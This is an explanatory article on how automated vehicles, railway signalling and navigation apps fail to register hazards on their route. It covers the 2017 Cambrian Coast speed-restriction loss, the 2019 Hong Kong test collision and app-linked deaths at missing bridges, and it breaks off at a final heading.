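# Situational awareness failures in automated transport: how systems miss hazards on their route, and how to guard against it

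## What it means for an automated system to be unaware of a hazard

Automated trains, cars and navigation services act on an internal picture of their surroundings and the route ahead, and they can lead people into danger when that picture omits or misrepresents a hazard. In May 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watch, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the crash as a failure of the car's perception that became serious because the driver did not notice the danger either. *Development of Situational Awareness Enhancing System for AV-to-Manual Handover and Other Tasks* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) suggests instead that the driver may have been attentive and probably trusted the car to cope.

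An automated system that is unaware of a hazard lacks what engineers call situational awareness, an internal picture of its surroundings and route that is complete and correct enough, early enough, to avoid the hazard. A hazard is a condition on or near the route that can cause harm, such as floodwater, a closed lane or a person in the road. Wang and colleagues define a hazard more narrowly, as a road user or object in the vehicle's path whose projected motion would bring it into conflict with the vehicle. That definition suits pedestrians and merging cars but fits a missing bridge less well, because the gap is neither an object nor in motion.

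### Endsley's three levels

The idea of situational awareness comes from research on people, much of it on pilots. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, published a definition in 1988 and a full theory in 1995. In her theory, awareness has three levels. A person first perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends what they mean, then projects what they will do next. A pilot sees another aircraft, understands that it is at the same altitude on a converging course, and expects the two to meet in forty seconds. Each level depends on the one below it, so a pilot who never sees the other aircraft cannot work out its course or predict where it will go.

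Endsley also defines situational awareness more briefly as "knowing what is going on around you", a definition quoted in the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023). The survey adds that this includes a sense of what is important. A person or machine that listed every object in view would therefore still lack awareness without identifying the one that mattered.

The theory describes what awareness consists of but not how to build it. The *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) makes this point and presents the JDL model alongside Endsley's levels. The JDL model, a scheme from American military research for combining data from many sensors, is more specific about the processing. The paper also notes that awareness can mean either the process that produces a picture of the situation or the picture itself.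 Accident investigators need to know both what the picture contained at the critical moment and how the system produced it.

The software in a self-driving car runs in stages, from sensing through perception and planning to control of the steering and brakes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) places situational awareness between perception and planning, where it turns detected objects into information the planner can use.

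### Whether a machine can be aware of anything

Li and colleagues reject this extension of the word, writing that situational awareness refers to the operator's awareness, not the vehicle's. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the car industry, partly supports them. It defines "receptivity", a person's ability to reliably turn their attention to a stimulus such as an alarm, as an aspect of consciousness, and applies the word only to human users. But it defines "monitor" to cover sensing and data processing by a human or a machine.

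The usual approach is to define awareness by function. If a system detects its surroundings, works out what they mean for its route and predicts how they will change, it has situational awareness in the sense that matters for safety engineering, whether or not it experiences anything. *AI Awareness* (2025) takes this approach, rating autonomous vehicles "high" on situational awareness and "no" on self-awareness, social awareness and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

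Li and colleagues' restriction of the term to human operators makes sense for studying the handover of control from car to driver, where everything depends on whether the driver is ready. It works badly for a driverless taxi, which has no operator in the car. If the taxi drives into deep water, no one's awareness has failed under their usage, and the failure would need another name. The functional definition is better for such cases.

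The objection is still a useful warning, because people who hear that a car is "aware" may well assume it can tell when it is unsure. A person who is aware of water on the road will usually also notice being unsure how deep it is, but the functional definition doesn't guarantee this ability. The "high" in *AI Awareness* describes the kind of task these vehicles perform, not how reliably they perform it. For safety, the "no" under metacognition is probably more important than the "high".

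### Five places where awareness can fail

An automated system's awareness of a hazard can fail at five stages: receiving data, detecting the hazard, interpreting it, predicting what will happen, and weighing the hazard in its decision. The middle three are the machine equivalents of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

Much of what an automated system must respond to is beyond the range of its own sensors, so it depends on data delivered from outside. Information about a speed restriction around the next bend or a road closure ten kilometres away has to come from a control centre, a map supplier or a road authority. If the data never arrives, even excellent sensors cannot make up for it, and the system cannot tell whether there is no hazard or the warning failed to arrive. European law addresses this problem directly in one small field, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself,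 sometimes with the help of sensors and markers in the building. Where the car relies on such outside information, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the information to stay available, compatible and secure throughout the operation.

An automated system detects hazards with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), often together with a stored map. Detection fails when the hazard is out of range or hidden, or when the software does not pick it out of the sensor data. Wang and colleagues separate visible hazards, such as a pedestrian who crosses against a red light in plain view, from invisible ones, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind an advertising board. In the second case, the board is the only early evidence of the hazard, and a system that responds only once the pedestrian appears has already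 lost most of its time to react.

Interpretation means classifying a detected object and working out what it implies for the vehicle. SAE International describes a driverless vehicle that stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over but turns out to be an empty bag. That mistake delays the vehicle by a few minutes. The reverse mistake, classifying a solid obstacle as something the vehicle can drive through, can be fatal. Even a correct label is not always enough. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* stresses that comprehension goes further than perception, even perception that adapts to the situation. Software can, for example, label every traffic cone in a row correctly and still not represent that together they close the lane.

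Prediction covers the future paths of other road users and the likelihood of a collision with them. Endsley's theory treats it as part of awareness, but in a car it also belongs partly to planning because, as *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* points out, such forecasts are central to choosing the vehicle's own trajectory. If a car detects a cyclist and classifies the cyclist correctly, but predicts a straight path when the cyclist is about to turn, only its prediction has failed.

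A system can forecast a hazard correctly and still make a bad decision. Endsley treated awareness and decision as separate, and the *Survey of Human Models* notes that people sometimes decide badly even when their awareness is excellent. Similarly, an automated system can detect a hazard and classify it correctly but give it too little weight against delay or some other factor, as when route-planning software treats a doubtful road as merely a slow one. Although this is not strictly a loss of awareness, it belongs with the other four because it puts the people on board in the same danger, and because an investigator who mistakes it for a detection failure will recommend better sensors, which would not fix the problem.

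Any of the five can produce a silent failure, in which the system gives no warning because it does not detect that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a car that keeps steering when its model of the road is no longer accurate, without asking the driver to take over. They tested a remedy on 48 drivers in a simulator. Depending on the group, the windscreen display showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, both, or neither. In the failure trials, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it. The boxes improved the drivers' situational awareness the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most.

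It is a clever way to make a silent failure visible, but it works only if somebody is looking through the windscreen and notices that a box is missing.

### How early is early enough

"Early enough" has a precise meaning when the remedy is to brake. A vehicle must recognise a stationary hazard at a distance d of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the time between recognition and the start of braking, and a the deceleration that the brakes deliver. The term v·t is the distance that the vehicle covers before it begins to slow. The term v²/(2a) is the distance it then needs to stop.

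With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) covers 14.5 m before braking and 105 m while braking, about 120 m in all. That deceleration is firm braking but well short of what a car can do on a dry road. A May 2026 proposal to amend the United Nations rules on automated driving sets the same figure, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the regulatory papers. At 17.9 m/s (40 mph), the total distance is 49 m. Reducing the speed by less than two fifths therefore cuts the distance by more than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

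Human drivers need longer to react. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object, with 95 per cent of drivers responding within 2.0 seconds, and American road designers allow 2.5. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the stopping distance at 65 mph rises to about 178 m. That is 58 m more than the machine needs, but the difference overstates the machine's advantage because the human figures include the time a driver takes to perceive the object, whereas the machine's half second begins only once recognition is complete. If the software takes another second to identify an object, the vehicle travels 29 m closer to it.

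Braking conditions matter more than reaction time at high speed. On a slippery road that halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², the 120 m becomes 225 m. Trains need even more room, with one travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² taking nearly 260 m to stop, even with a half-second reaction. This is a large part of why railways send restrictions to the train in advance instead of relying on someone to see the trouble ahead.

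The same condition can be used to calculate the highest speed from which a vehicle can stop in time, given how far ahead it can recognise a hazard. *Sight Distance of Automated Vehicle Considering Highway Vertical* applies this reasoning to hills, using simulation to find how far a lidar sensor can reach on the gradients that current highway design allows, and from that the speed limit an automated vehicle would need. In Wang and colleagues' scenario with the advertising board, the board comes into view at about 60 m. With the values above, a vehicle that treats the board as a warning from that point can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) or less.

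The European regulation on valet parking requires the manufacturer to specify a maximum speed, a safety distance, and the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to. The speed may not exceed 30 km/h, at which the formula gives 13 m. That distance is enough if the system recognises a small child at 20 m but not if it does so at 10 m, so a speed limit alone would show little about whether the system can stop in time.

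### Road, lane and path

A vehicle can avoid a hazard by braking or by taking another route. If the road ahead is flooded, the vehicle may have to respond by the last junction before the water, several kilometres back. It therefore helps to separate three scales of routing: the road or track, the lane, and the path within the lane. Routing at any of these scales is safety-critical when a wrong choice can injure or kill.

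SAE International divides driving in a similar way, using a scheme from the psychologist John Michon. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to travel, and by which roads. Tactical effort covers choosing a speed and manoeuvring in traffic, such as overtaking and changing lanes. Operational effort covers the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane or steer it around a sudden obstacle. The European Commission's legal definitions of tactical and operational functions are broadly similar. These levels correspond only loosely to road, lane and path, since choosing a speed is tactical even on a single-lane road, and a train has a track and a speed but no lanes.

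SAE International defines the "dynamic driving task", the job that an automated driving system takes over, to include tactical and operational work but not strategic work, such as choosing the route. It treats route choice as the user's responsibility, even when navigation software does part of it. This is reasonable enough for a private car, but SAE International acknowledges that software may also choose the route in a driverless taxi fleet. The driving software can then encounter a closed or flooded road at close range because of a routing decision that was outside its defined task.

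### Conditions, fallbacks and checks

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving, within set conditions, with no human driver. SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, however, a person must still be ready to take over on request. Partial automation (Level 2), such as Autopilot in the Florida crash, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road.

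The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is approved to operate. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, by day, at up to 25 mph. Some limits, like the edge of the base, are easy to check against a map. Other conditions change during a trip, and SAE International leaves the automated driving system (ADS) to determine when a change such as bad weather or hidden lane markings calls for a fallback. If heavy rain is outside the domain, a system that fails to recognise the rain will not detect that it has left the domain.

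A fallback is what the system does when it fails, leaves its approved conditions or cannot decide. At Level 3, the automated driving system may hand the fallback to the person in the driving seat after continuing to drive for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5, it must be able to perform the fallback without a person.

The fallback is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a drafting proposal for the UN rules, calls this a "mitigated risk condition" and lists the possible stopping places as the lane itself, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot. Some risk remains under either name, since a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard to others.

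Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving. In the case of the empty bag, a remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras and tells it to proceed. SAE International uses a separate term, remote driving, for steering or braking from a distance. Under SAE's definition, remote assistance begins when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage, so nothing prompts a vehicle in silent failure to request it.

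A run-time monitor is a separate check that detects, during operation, when the main system can no longer be trusted. SAE International expects an automated driving system to monitor its own performance, but a self-check that relies on the same faulty picture of the surroundings as the main system may well miss the error. A monitor is most useful when it uses different evidence or a different method, and it needs a safe fallback that can take control when it detects a problem.

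A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In January 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited comments on draft UN rules in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case for the automated driving system (ADS) and provided for monitoring after deployment. Producing and checking such evidence, before and during service, is called assurance. For hazards on the route, assurance has to cover the data that reaches the vehicle from outside as well as the software on board.

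## Railway signalling that lost its speed restrictions: the Cambrian Coast line, 2017

In October 2017, the signalling on the Cambrian Coast line in north-west Wales stopped sending trains a set of temporary speed restrictions, while the screen in the control centre continued to show them as in force. The signalling follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. Nobody was hurt, and the incident is known outside the railway mainly because the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) had the supplier build a replica of the system and work out from the code how it had failed. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) is an unusually detailed account of how a working system can lose its record of a hazard without anyone noticing.

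### How a temporary restriction reaches a train

Since 2011 the Cambrian lines have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which works without signals beside the track. A computer at the Machynlleth control centre, the radio block centre, sends each train a "movement authority" by radio, which gives it permission to travel along a specified part of the line and sets the maximum speed. A screen in the cab displays the limit, and equipment on the train supervises the speed automatically.

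The radio block centre keeps permanent speed restrictions in memory that survives a restart. For a temporary restriction, a signaller types the place and speed into a terminal. A server called GEST (from the French for a workstation for managing temporary signalling) saves a copy on disk and passes the restriction to the radio block centre. The centre holds it in volatile memory, which a restart wipes, and includes it in the authorities it sends to trains. It also reports to the server which restrictions it is holding. The server compares these with what the signaller typed, and the terminal marks each restriction on a map of the line, with green flags if the two versions agree and red flags if they do not.

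Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force in October 2017, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. The warning time is the distance at which a person at the crossing can first see the train, divided by the train's speed. A crossing that gives ten seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h therefore gives less than four seconds at 80 km/h.

### The restart on 19 October

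Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as designed. Equipment on a train at Machynlleth had requested a stretch of line that it had already released and that was now assigned to another train. The software responds to such conflicts with a controlled restart, known as a rollover, because continuing could be unpredictable and possibly unsafe. Rollovers happened 10 to 12 times a year. Three trains waited without movement authorities until about 23:19, when staff authorised normal working.

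After every rollover, the GEST server is meant to send the radio block centre a fresh copy of the temporary restrictions. This time it sent none, and the radio block centre treated its empty list as meaning that no restrictions existed.

The server's software consists of several threads, which are small programs that run side by side. One exchanged data with the radio block centre, another exchanged data with the signallers' terminal, and the Operation thread carried data between them. When the supplier's engineers stopped the Operation thread in the laboratory, they reproduced what had happened in Wales, and they found no other failure that matched. The two threads with outside links had watchdogs, simple run-time monitors that checked every half second that those links were intact. No alarm was raised because both links were intact and the Operation thread had no watchdog.

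RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the Operation thread. The server stored each speed restriction as two records linked by a shared identity code. One record gave the restriction's position in kilometres, and the other gave its distance from a beacon on the track. If a server found one record without the other when it took over, the thread stopped, because the programmers had not written code to handle corrupt data. The standby server updated its database from the first server every five seconds, so it could copy corrupt records too.

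All the data had been correct at the previous rollover, on 27 September. The thread may therefore have been dead for up to three weeks, during which trains kept receiving the correct restrictions from the radio block centre's own memory.

### A screen that showed the intended state

After a rollover, trains could not move until a signaller had compared the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list and then clicked a button to unlock the radio block centre. The server was supposed to keep the button inactive if the radio block centre's data did not match what the signallers had entered.

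The Operation thread sent the terminal an update only when something changed. After the thread stopped, the terminal received no updates and kept displaying the restrictions from before the rollover, with green flags. The unlock button was also active. A signaller who carefully checked the screen against the printed list would have found a perfect match, because both showed the restrictions that were supposed to be in force rather than those the radio block centre actually held.

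There were two faint clues. Normally the flags turn red during a rollover, disappear, and come back one at a time as the server verifies each restriction. With the thread stopped, they all come back at once, already green, but nobody had told signallers to watch for this. The laboratory tests also produced an "unknown exception" message on a support terminal. At Machynlleth that terminal is in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and neither the training nor the manual explained the message. For the signallers this was a silent failure, even though one part of the software had probably reported an error. Simon French, then the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement published with RAIB's report that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

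### Four trains and one report

Passenger services began at 07:17 the next morning. Three trains passed over the affected line, and none of their drivers reported anything wrong. The fourth was the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli. At about 10:02, between Barmouth and Llanaber, it ran at about 80 km/h towards a level crossing where a 30 km/h restriction had applied since 2014. After the crossing, the driver reported a fault with the information on the cab screen. A technician at Machynlleth investigated and found that no train on the Cambrian lines was receiving temporary speed restrictions.

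Drivers were required to read about restrictions in a weekly notice and to report any that the cab screen did not show. On an ordinary British line, they would also have had signs beside the track and magnets between the rails that set off a warning in the cab. The Cambrian system replaced these with the screen, so drivers had only their memory of the notice to check it against. RAIB suggests that railway staff rely so heavily on the displayed speed that it may override what they remember. Drivers noticed that a restriction was missing only one time in four, and by then the train had passed the place where the restriction mattered.

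RAIB made no recommendation about drivers' use of the notices because the signalling was supposed to manage temporary restrictions safely without relying on anyone's memory. That seems fair to the drivers, but it means that safety depended almost entirely on the integrity of the software.

### What safety integrity level 4 demands

Railway engineers grade safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), the highest being SIL 4. The European specification for the Cambrian signalling associated SIL 4 with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous operation. It required SIL 4 for the function that prevents a train from exceeding its permitted speed, and made no exception for temporary restrictions.

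The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), designed the radio block centre to SIL 4 but the GEST server only to SIL 2. This was acceptable while the radio block centre held verified data. After a rollover, the data came from the GEST server, and Ansaldo STS relied on the signaller's check of the screen to compensate for the server's lower rating.

Whether a human check can do that depends on its independence. The chance that a rollover leaves trains without their restrictions and nobody notices is

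P(reload fails) × P(check misses it, given that the reload has failed)

There are 11 rollovers a year, or about one every 800 hours, so meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ an hour requires this product to be no more than 8 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose, for illustration, that the reload fails once in a thousand rollovers. The signallers could then miss at most eight in every 10,000 failures, a hard standard to meet for people checking a screen late at night, even if the screen is correct. On the Cambrian lines, the fault that prevented the reload also froze the screen, making it what engineers call a single point of failure. The probability that the signallers would miss the failure was therefore close to 1, and the check added almost no protection.

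The figure of 10⁻⁹ also covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out. A design error in software can produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Nobody can test every combination of conditions in a complex program, so the European standards prescribe how to develop it. Developers write down the requirements, check each stage of the design against the one before, and test the finished code against the requirements. A claim that software meets SIL 4 is therefore largely a claim about how it was developed. If a requirement is missing at the start, developers can follow every later step correctly and still not find the gap.

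### How the design checks missed it

RAIB found no explicit requirement, in either the system or the software requirements, that data sent to the signallers' screen take a different path from data sent to the radio block centre. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the code. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the paths needed to be separate.

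The hazard analysis considered that the display might show wrong restrictions, and it required the display always to agree with the radio block centre. But it did not identify that both functions depended on one thread, and RAIB could not establish why. The test meant to cover this requirement did not check whether signallers would be alerted if the software failed.

The Cambrian version of GEST derived from one that Ansaldo STS was developing for a French high-speed line. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, had seen no independent assessment of that product and raised an observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that the product had no safety case of its own because SNCF, the French state railway, had not required one, and supplied SNCF's review of the French signalling system as a whole. The assessor accepted this and closed the observation. Hitachi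 later told RAIB that a separate safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB concluded that the documents offered instead were inadequate because they did not identify how dependable the storage and automatic reloading of restrictions needed to be.

The French design was also unfinished when the assessor relied on it. Its engineers later moved temporary restrictions into non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a restart. They wanted to spare track maintenance staff, who worked at a separate site from the signallers, from verifying restrictions after every rollover, but the change also removed the weakness. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines but considered it unnecessary because the signallers there were already checking the screen.

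Network Rail, which owns the line and had bought the system, missed the same gaps. It had hired contractors with experience of similar projects and set up review groups, but had not asked these groups or the assessor to examine the GEST specifications critically. RAIB judged that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to do so itself.

Under industry rules, a temporary speed restriction should not normally last more than six months, but the seven on the Cambrian Coast were imposed between 2014 and 2016. Network Rail had kept them temporary because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. If it had made them permanent, they would have been in the memory that survived the rollover.

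### Lost records and slow repairs

Staff lost much of the evidence while restoring the service. The technician tried to restart the radio block centre at about 10:11, without success, and after several more attempts called Ansaldo STS at about 11:51. On the support engineer's advice, staff deleted the server's database and re-entered all the restrictions. A test train confirmed that the restrictions were reaching the cab, and normal working resumed at 15:50. Nobody had saved the database or the server's event log, because neither company had issued guidance on what to keep, so RAIB could say only that corruption was the probable cause. The evidence for corruption is still strong. When staff loaded the standby server with the first server's data during the recovery, it displayed the same "unknown exception" message that engineers later saw in the laboratory. The first server restarted successfully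 after staff cleared its database.

RAIB made five recommendations. Stewart (2020), writing for the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, reported that Hitachi had implemented one and that work on the other four was continuing. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023), two were still open in June 2023. Stewart (2024) closed both in March 2024.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Outcome |
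|---|---|---|
| 1. A mandatory safety assurance procedure for clients buying high-integrity software | Network Rail | Closed by June 2023 |
| 2. A review of safety processes for designing and validating such software | Hitachi | Implemented by December 2020 |
| 3. Better collection and sharing of lessons from software failures | Network Rail | Closed in March 2024 |
| 4. A procedure for preserving data after a failure on the Cambrian lines | Network Rail and Hitachi | Closed by June 2023 |
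| 5. A technical fix, to SIL 4, that keeps the restrictions correct after a rollover | Hitachi | Closed in March 2024 |

Recommendation 5 matters most for trains on this line. Hitachi's solution was to give the radio block centre non-volatile memory, as on the French line. It first proposed to finish by December 2020, then by June 2021. The new system has been in use since May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident. Stewart reports that tests have shown the 2017 failure can no longer occur. Testing cannot guarantee that the software as a whole is sound, so that claim rests mainly on compliance with the European development standards. The original developers were also supposed to follow earlier versions of those standards, and much therefore depends on whether clients and assessors now examine the requirements more closely. The first recommendation led to a new industry standard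 intended to help them do so.

### The collision on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line

On 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong during an overnight test of new signalling. Like the Cambrian line's signalling, it followed fixed rules and was missing protective data, in this case after a switch to a standby computer. *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), the official investigation by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), describes a system with three computers for each section of line. The second continuously mirrored the first. The third, an unusual addition, was to take over if both of the others failed.

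The designers worried that a fault in the first two computers might spread to the third along with their data, so they chose not to copy some kinds of data. These included data on conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where two trains' paths meet. The third computer was supposed to rebuild this data from trackside equipment and its own database when it took control, but a programming error in a software change of July 2017 prevented this.

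That night's drill, with 34 trains, simulated the failure of the first two computers. The third computer took over without a conflict zone at the Central crossover, so the automatic train protection allowed two trains onto it at once, one at 19 km/h and the other at 31 km/h. A driver pressed the emergency stop button too late. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

The two failures had nearly opposite causes. On the Cambrian lines, the standby server copied everything, probably including the corrupted data. In Hong Kong, the designers avoided that danger by not copying the conflict-zone data, but the third computer then failed to rebuild it. Assurance failed in more similar ways. The Hong Kong design documents did not mention this omission, so nobody devised a test of whether the third computer could rebuild the data. An independent assessor had warned in February and March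 2019 that the chance of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high, but its remit did not cover whether the system was ready for tests with trains. EMSD also criticised the operator, MTR, for relying too heavily on its contractor.

Tang's personal blog post *18 march 2019 twl mtr crash report* (2019), which reproduces the findings of MTR's own panel, reports a further error: the software did not stop the third computer from taking control while conflict-zone protection was absent. The source is weak but consistent with the official account, in which the computer did take control in that condition. MTR did not resume on-site train tests of the new system until June 2024, initially with a single train (MTR Corporation, *New Signalling System for MTR Tsuen Wan Line Begins On-site Train Test*, 2024).

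### Guards against losing the data

The most direct remedy is to keep the data in storage that survives a restart, so that nothing has to be reloaded. This would have prevented the Cambrian incident, but it would not help where the stored data is wrong, or where a standby computer has to build its own data, as in Hong Kong.

Checking that trains are receiving the restrictions can catch a wider range of faults, because it works wherever along the path the data was lost. After the 2017 incident, whenever a rollover occurred, staff at Machynlleth entered every restriction by hand and ran a test train before resuming normal service. They later replaced this procedure with a second, deliberate restart, then used a separate data logger to verify that the restrictions had loaded. Maintenance staff also confirmed every day that the system was transmitting restrictions to trains. On 20 October, such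 a check would have had to happen before 07:17 to catch the fault before any passenger train ran that day, and by noon all four trains had passed.

The system can also forbid all movement after a restart until a person or another system confirms the data. The Cambrian signalling already had this guard, the unlock button, but the confirmation depended on the thread that had stopped. To be useful, the confirmation has to come from the computer that controls the trains, by a separate path, and the system has to treat a missing reply as a failure. RAIB found that either separate data paths or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss of the speed restrictions.

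HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, uses a safer arrangement, which its operator described in a response that Stewart reproduces. The trackside computers that control train movements also store the restrictions, and when the control centre's system restarts, it rebuilds its display from the data they send. If a trackside computer restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area, so lost data should delay a train.

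## Navigation apps that sent drivers to a missing bridge

Navigation apps usually have no cautious default like the one on HS1. If the map has no record of a closure, the app treats the road as open, much as the Cambrian radio block centre treated an empty list as meaning there were no restrictions. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drove off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, and drowned in the creek below. His family says he was following Google Maps.

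### The bridge over Snow Creek

Paxson was on his way home from his daughter's ninth birthday party. His family said he had never been to the house before, although it was only about ten minutes' drive from his own. It was around 11 p.m. and raining, and the road was unlit. His Jeep fell about 20 feet. The family's lawyers told WSOC-TV that more than ten hours passed before anyone found him.

The bridge had collapsed in 2013 and nobody had repaired it. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). Neither the state nor the local authorities maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved.

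Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in September 2023, along with two companies and a local businessman who, she says, owned or controlled the bridge and the surrounding land. Her main allegation against Google, summarised in *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* (Gilbert, 2023), is that the company had received warnings and kept suggesting the route. A Hickory resident reported the missing bridge through the app's "Suggest an edit" feature in September 2020, and again two months later. Google confirmed both reports by email and described them as "in review". The family's lawyers included copies of those emails in the court filing, so there is good evidence that the reports reached Google. Their claim that Google then did nothing is harder to check from outside.

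The lawyers also allege that the problem continued after the accident. They suggested the same edit in October 2022 and received a message that Google had published it, yet they say that Google Maps was still sending drivers over the bridge on 6 April 2023. WCNC Charlotte looked at two screenshots of the location. MapQuest, a rival service, showed a break in the road at the creek, while Google Maps showed a continuous road. This suggests that a map company could find out about the collapse, though it doesn't establish when MapQuest did.

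Google's spokesman, José Castañeda, expressed sympathy for the family and said that the company aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. He neither confirmed nor denied that Google had ignored the reports. The family asked for a jury trial. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) sets out for students the questions a jury would have to decide, including whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and how far the bridge's owners were to blame. At the time of the September 2023 coverage, the case was newly filed and there had been no ruling on any of the allegations.

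### How the missing closure makes a road look best

Route-planning software stores the road network as links that meet at junctions. Each link has a weight, usually its expected travel time in minutes, and the software finds the route with the lowest total. It first records the time from the start to each neighbouring junction. It then repeatedly takes the unexplored junction with the lowest total and extends the search along the links that leave it, replacing a junction's recorded total whenever it finds a lower one. The search ends when the destination has the lowest total remaining. This is Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, and commercial services use faster variants of it. The search follows fixed rules, although the travel times may come from machine learning.

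When a road is closed, routing software deletes its link from the map or gives it an infinite travel time, so no chosen route includes it. If the closure isn't recorded, the software estimates the link's travel time as usual, by dividing its length by the expected speed. A missing bridge 50 m long on a 35 mph road therefore adds only about three seconds to a route, and congestion never increases that estimate because no cars use the bridge. If it offers a short way across a creek, the software will probably prefer it to every passable route.

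Suppose that the route over a bridge takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 14. With no closure on record, the software picks the bridge. Now let p be the chance that the bridge has collapsed, and count driving off it as a loss of 100,000 minutes. The expected cost of the bridge route is

10 + 100,000p

and the detour is better when this exceeds 14, so when p is greater than 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. One doubtful report is enough to pass that threshold. Even if only one such report in a thousand were true, the expected loss would be 100 minutes, against four minutes saved.

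A loss of 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days, is also far too low for a death. Thirty years of life is nearly 16 million minutes, which would lower the threshold to about one in four million. However, the calculation assumes that every driver who reaches the gap goes over the edge. If half stopped in time, the threshold would double. Neither correction changes the conclusion much when there is a specific report about a specific bridge. But nobody can estimate the risk on every ordinary road to one part in four million, so this is a rule for handling evidence of danger and wouldn't work for planning routes in general.

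Providers can consider more than the individual driver's travel time when choosing routes. In a test in ten cities, Google gave some drivers slower routes and congestion improved, according to Smith (2026) in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article in a partisan outlet that objects to the practice. Software could likewise send drivers on a longer route to avoid a bridge that someone has reported missing.

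### Bareilly and the California fires

Three men on their way to a wedding died early on 24 November 2024 when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga River, near Bareilly in northern India. The app's role is less certain than these facts. Police officials told the *Hindustan Times* that the driver had followed Google Maps, but the news agency AFP wrote only that the men "reportedly" did so (*India probes Google Maps after three deaths*, The Standard, 2024). Google said it was assisting the investigation.

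Police opened a case against four engineers from the state's Public Works Department and an unnamed Google Maps official, according to Deccan Herald's *PWD, Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case*. India TV (2024) reported that the case named the engineers and some unknown persons, and that Google's regional officer was under investigation but not yet named. In India, opening such a case starts an investigation and is not a finding of guilt. Within days, the department had put barriers on the bridge and Google had removed the route (ETV Bharat, *Bareilly Bridge Accident*, 2024), though either step would have been possible before the accident.

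In December 2017, the hazard was a moving one, the Skirball Fire, which burned beside a motorway in Los Angeles. The city's police warned drivers against relying on apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which Google also owns, according to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). The best evidence comes from a *USA Today* reporter who asked Waze for a way round the closed motorway. It suggested back streets that led towards the fire, where a police officer was blocking the road. HotHardware's *Google's Waze Navigation Rerouting AI Directed Drivers Through Raging California Wildfires* retells the episode.

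The reason the apps chose such streets has to be inferred. City councilman Paul Koretz argued in a motion that they did so because their data showed no traffic there, according to the Orange County Register's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (2017). A planner based on travel time would behave this way, since the evacuation had left the streets empty and therefore fast. The police were not alleging a systematic fault in the apps, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017).

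Waze worked with the city's transport department to enter closures by hand. Mashable (2017) reported around 110 closed road segments on the Thursday morning, and Carrier Management (2017) reported about 150 the same day, adding that Waze was struggling to keep up with the fires. A fire may cross a road before anyone has finished entering the last closure, whereas there is plenty of time to correct a map for a bridge that has been down for nine years.

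### What 158 news reports show

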